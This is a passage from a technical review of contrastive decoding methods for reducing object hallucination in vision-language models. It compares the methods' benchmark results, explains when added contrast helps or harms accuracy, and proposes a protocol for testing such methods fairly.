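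These averages also leave out the failures. When SID turned a right answer into a wrong one, the true object lost 0.76 points and the false object that replaced it gained 1.52, a swing of 2.28 points. The swings were 0.81 for AvisC and 0.35 for ICD, so ICD could overturn a right answer only if the true object's lead was already very small.

### Why more contrast helps some methods and harms others

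The contrast strength α multiplies the change in the lead but can't reverse its direction. Chen and colleagues raised it from 1 to 3 on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Method | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| VCD | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 83.1% | 87.2% |

ICD usually pushes towards the right answer, but too weakly. The answers it corrected gained 0.64 points on average, and tripling the strength raises such a gain to 1.92 points, enough to overcome a larger deficit. Tripling the strength of SID also triples its harmful swings, so a swing of 2.28 points becomes 6.84, which can overturn even a confident right answer.

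How consistently a method pushes towards the right answer matters more here than how hard it pushes on average. SID's average CGM is three times ICD's, but its CGM has the wrong sign on a quarter of the questions. Raising the contrast strength can also make sampling less random, which may have contributed to the gains of ICD and AvisC.

#### Other models

A method that is reliable on one model may fail on another. The next table shows accuracy and, in brackets, the share of questions with a positive CGM.

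| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InstructBLIP-7B | InstructBLIP-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 87.2% | 47.2% | 21.8% |
| VCD | 69.2% (42%) | 85.1% (61%) | 41.2% (34%) | 20.6% (41%) |
| ICD | 77.5% (94%) | 87.7% (83%) | 41.7% (42%) | 12.8% (6%) |
| SID | 81.5% (75%) | 93.0% (97%) | 50.1% (75%) | 31.6% (88%) |
| AvisC | 83.1% (98%) | 91.0% (99%) | 71.3% (97%) | 39.8% (92%) |

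Chen and colleagues emphasize that the main differences between the methods persist across models. This is true of SID and AvisC but clearly not of ICD, which almost always helped LLaVA-1.5-7B but pushed the larger InstructBLIP away from the right answer on 94% of the questions. In this test, the misleading instruction replaced LLaVA's system prompt, but in InstructBLIP it reached only the component that extracts the image vectors.

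Contrast can push towards the right answer on most questions and still lower accuracy. With VCD on LLaVA-1.5-13B, CGM was positive on 61% of the questions, yet accuracy fell by two points.

A good result at one position does not guarantee a good caption. AvisC had the highest average CGM on all four models, but in the same paper it slightly increased the share of AMBER descriptions that contained a false object.

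### How the influence of the image changes over an answer

A caption requires a measurement at every token. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, use the difference between two runs for this purpose. In one run, the model receives the image. In the other, zeros replace the visual features, and the text stays the same. For each token they calculate

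gap = ln p(token with image) − ln p(token without image)

If "fork" has a probability of 0.30 with the image and 0.10 without it, the gap in log-probability is ln 3, or about 1.10. If "and" has a probability of 0.9 with or without the image, the gap is zero.

In LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of 30 COCO images, the gap averaged 0.39 in the first half and 0.07 in the second. A gap of 0.39 means the image makes a token about 48% more probable, and a gap of 0.07 means about 7%. In Shikra, another open model with 7 billion parameters, the gap fell from 1.13 to 0.41.

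Zhao, Wang and colleagues conclude that the language prior comes to dominate as the answer gets longer, but the gap between the runs with and without the image could shrink for other reasons. Captions often end with general remarks about the atmosphere, which depend little on the picture. The model is also given the caption so far in the run without the image. Once the caption has mentioned a plate and a fork, the model can predict "table" from the text alone, so the gap shrinks even if the model is still using the image in the other run.

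The gap for InstructBLIP was close to zero throughout. InstructBLIP clearly uses images in other tests, so the method probably fails to measure the model's visual dependence.

#### Does a small gap reveal a hallucination?

A small gap is only weak evidence of a false object. On 50 COCO images, the gap predicted which tokens CHAIR would count as hallucinated with an AUC of 0.588, where guessing gives 0.5. Zhao, Wang and colleagues report that this beats the entropy of the model's prediction, at 0.380, and its confidence, at 0.401. But an AUC below 0.5 means that a signal ranks tokens worse than guessing, so it would do better reversed. Reversing entropy would give 0.620, which is better than the gap.

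Hallucinated objects are also rare among all the words in a caption. They made up 1.60% of the tenth of tokens with the smallest gaps and 0.43% of the tenth with the second-largest gaps. A method that penalizes every token in the smallest-gap tenth will therefore mostly penalize harmless words.

#### SAFE's benchmark results

Zhao, Wang and colleagues built a decoding method, SAFE, on this measurement. With beam search, SAFE averages the difference between the runs over the last five tokens, converts the average to a number between 0 and 1, and lowers a candidate's score if that number is below 0.3. The penalty weakens as visual evidence accumulates. VCD instead adds the difference to every logit.

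On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open-ended questions, SAFE scored 3.55 with LLaVA-1.5, compared with 1.49 for beam search alone and 1.69 for the best competing method. A single GPT-based judge gave the ratings, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues warn that it may favour SAFE's cautious answers. By their own criterion, the number of tokens that depended on the image rose only from 42 to 50 across all 96 answers. Such a small change inside the model is hard to reconcile with a score more than twice as high.

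The other results for LLaVA-1.5 are mixed. On the random POPE questions, accuracy rose from 86.7% with beam search to 89.0%. On the adversarial questions, it fell from 83.6% to 82.6%, and the published figures imply that the model wrongly answered "yes" to about 17% of the questions about absent objects, up from about 9%. CHAIR-S fell from 56.2% to 53.0%, but the captions were 7% shorter and mentioned slightly fewer of the real objects.

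SAFE fails in a different way on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images. Its overall score was almost the same as with ordinary sampling (34.1%, compared with 33.7%), but its score rose from 45.8% to 51.7% in the humanities and social sciences and fell from 32.0% to 23.3% in science. Zhao, Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to questions that require knowledge the image doesn't contain. InstructBLIP also lost points in science, though Shikra gained some.

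### Conditions for help and harm

Contrast can help only if the visual evidence, as the model interprets it, favours the right answer. Li, Wang and colleagues point out that contrasting two runs doesn't control which part of the picture the original run relies on. Visual illusions are an extreme case because the picture itself is misleading. On HallusionBench, which includes such illusions, Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that VCD lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's errors due to language from 35% to 30%, while the share due to illusions rose from 42% to 45%.

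A comparison by Zhang, Jin and colleagues also suggests that the quality of the evidence matters. They tested newer models with greedy decoding and open-ended questions, so neither random sampling nor a push towards "yes" can explain the results. Food-101 consists of photographs of dishes to identify. VizWiz consists of photographs and questions from blind people, and 166 of the 512 questions in this test had no answer in the picture. The scores give credit for correct answers, without VCD first and with VCD second:

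| Model | Food-101 | VizWiz | Unanswerable VizWiz questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.4 → 28.3 | 26.3 → 24.6 | 23.5% → 12.7% |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | 33.9 → 38.2 | 19.4 → 16.4 | 25.3% → 6.0% |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 43.0 → 43.6 | 29.2 → 25.2 | 10.8% → 4.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 17.1 → 19.1 | 24.4 → 22.6 | 10.8% → 7.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.9 → 57.0 | 37.5 → 35.4 | 16.3% → 15.1% |

VCD improved dish recognition in four of the five models, by up to 4.4 points, which is some of the best evidence that it can improve how a model uses an image. On VizWiz it made all five worse. They declined fewer of the unanswerable questions and also scored lower on the answers they gave. When a photograph doesn't show what the user asks about, VCD has no useful evidence to amplify.

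The degraded run must also lose the evidence for the right answer without gaining new biases. The danger is that the noise leaves most of this evidence in place but lowers the logit of a wrong answer. Predictions that are merely similar to the original ones do no harm, although Lee, Tsai and Chiu suggest that noise and downsampling spoil the most right answers because the predictions from these images often stay close to the original ones, so subtracting them risks subtracting the right answer.

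In one test of SAFE, removing the visual information more completely worked better. On MMHal-Bench, replacing the visual features with zeros scored 3.55 and replacing them with a learned "no image" vector scored 3.48. Shuffling the features scored 3.22, and replacing them with random noise scored 3.15. However, these scores depend on the same single judge.

Contrast becomes risky when the answer depends on outside knowledge. Suppose a question shows a circuit and asks for a physical law. In this invented example, the model's prior knowledge favours the right answer by 2 points, but an irrelevant detail in the drawing favours a wrong one by 1.2, so the right answer leads by 0.8. If the degraded run loses all the visual evidence, VCD at a strength of 1 doubles the 1.2 to 2.4 and leaves the 2 unchanged, so the wrong answer now leads by 0.4. The contrast gives the useful prior less weight relative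 to the misleading visual detail. This would explain the losses on science questions, but no one has tested it by varying the knowledge a question requires while keeping the image the same.

### A test protocol

Bendre and colleagues recommend that researchers compare any new decoding method with greedy decoding and with controls that contain no information about the image. Together with the checks in the other studies, this leads to the following protocol:

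1. Run greedy decoding with and without the contrast. Anything that makes sampling less random can raise a score, and contrastive decoding does this. *NoLan* (2026) reports that VCD lowered the average entropy of LLaVA-1.5's predictions from 0.65 to 0.46 on POPE and from 2.99 to 0.86 on MME.
2. If the method uses sampling, test the plausibility constraint alone at the same β. Only an improvement beyond this control can come from the contrast.
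3. On yes-or-no questions, replace the contrast with a constant added to the logit of "yes". Choose the constant on separate questions, so that it has no unfair advantage. If it does as well as the contrast, the second run has contributed nothing except a different threshold. For multiple-choice questions, rotate the options instead, as in CONCOR.
4. For captions, replace the contrast with random noise that has the same mean, standard deviation and range, and average the results over several runs. If the captions don't get worse, the contrast wasn't adding useful information.
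5. Report how often the model says "yes" to present objects (the true positive rate) and to absent ones (the false positive rate). Accuracy alone can hide a shift towards "yes", which helped on some image collections and hurt on others in the tests by Yin and colleagues.
6. Count corrected and spoiled answers separately. A net gain of 200 answers could mean 215 corrections and 15 new errors, or 500 and 300. The second method would mislead many more users who would have received a right answer without it. With sampling, two ordinary runs should also be compared, because some answers change by chance.
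7. Give every method the same prompt and length limit for captions, and report the average length and the share of real objects mentioned. Even with an equal limit, a method can make fewer errors by saying less.
8. Measure time and memory on the same hardware. With beam search, SAFE took an average of 78 seconds per answer, compared with 34 for beam search alone. A larger model may be a better use of the computation. On CONCOR, LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 87.2% without contrast, the same as the 7B version with AvisC at its higher strength, and one run of the larger model takes about as much computation as two runs of the smaller one.

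### Model sizes and access

No one has yet applied all these checks to a large model. CONCOR covers four models from 2023 with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and SAFE's tests cover three with 7 billion. Bendre and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Zhang, Jin and colleagues used nine with about 4 to 8 billion. The scaling test in *Beyond Logits* (2026), which adds a contrast between attention patterns to VCD, also stops at LLaVA-1.5-13B. That test compares the combined method with VCD, so it doesn't show whether the method beats greedy decoding.

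Results may differ in much larger models. If these models are more often confident and right, the plausibility constraint will leave fewer answers for the contrast to change. Their remaining errors may still come from strong priors, as in the counting tests with altered images, but the constraint would also prevent the contrast from correcting many of those errors.

Users of closed models usually can't try VCD. At every token, it needs the logits of all plausible candidates from both the original and the degraded run, and it must feed the chosen token back into both. Commercial services typically return only the finished text or the probabilities of a few top tokens. A top token in the original run may be missing from the degraded run's list, in which case VCD can't calculate its contrasted logit. For a one-word yes-or-no answer, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from both runs would be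 enough, if the service provides them. SID, AvisC and SAFE also change the image vectors or the computation inside the model, so only the developer or someone else with the model's weights can use them.
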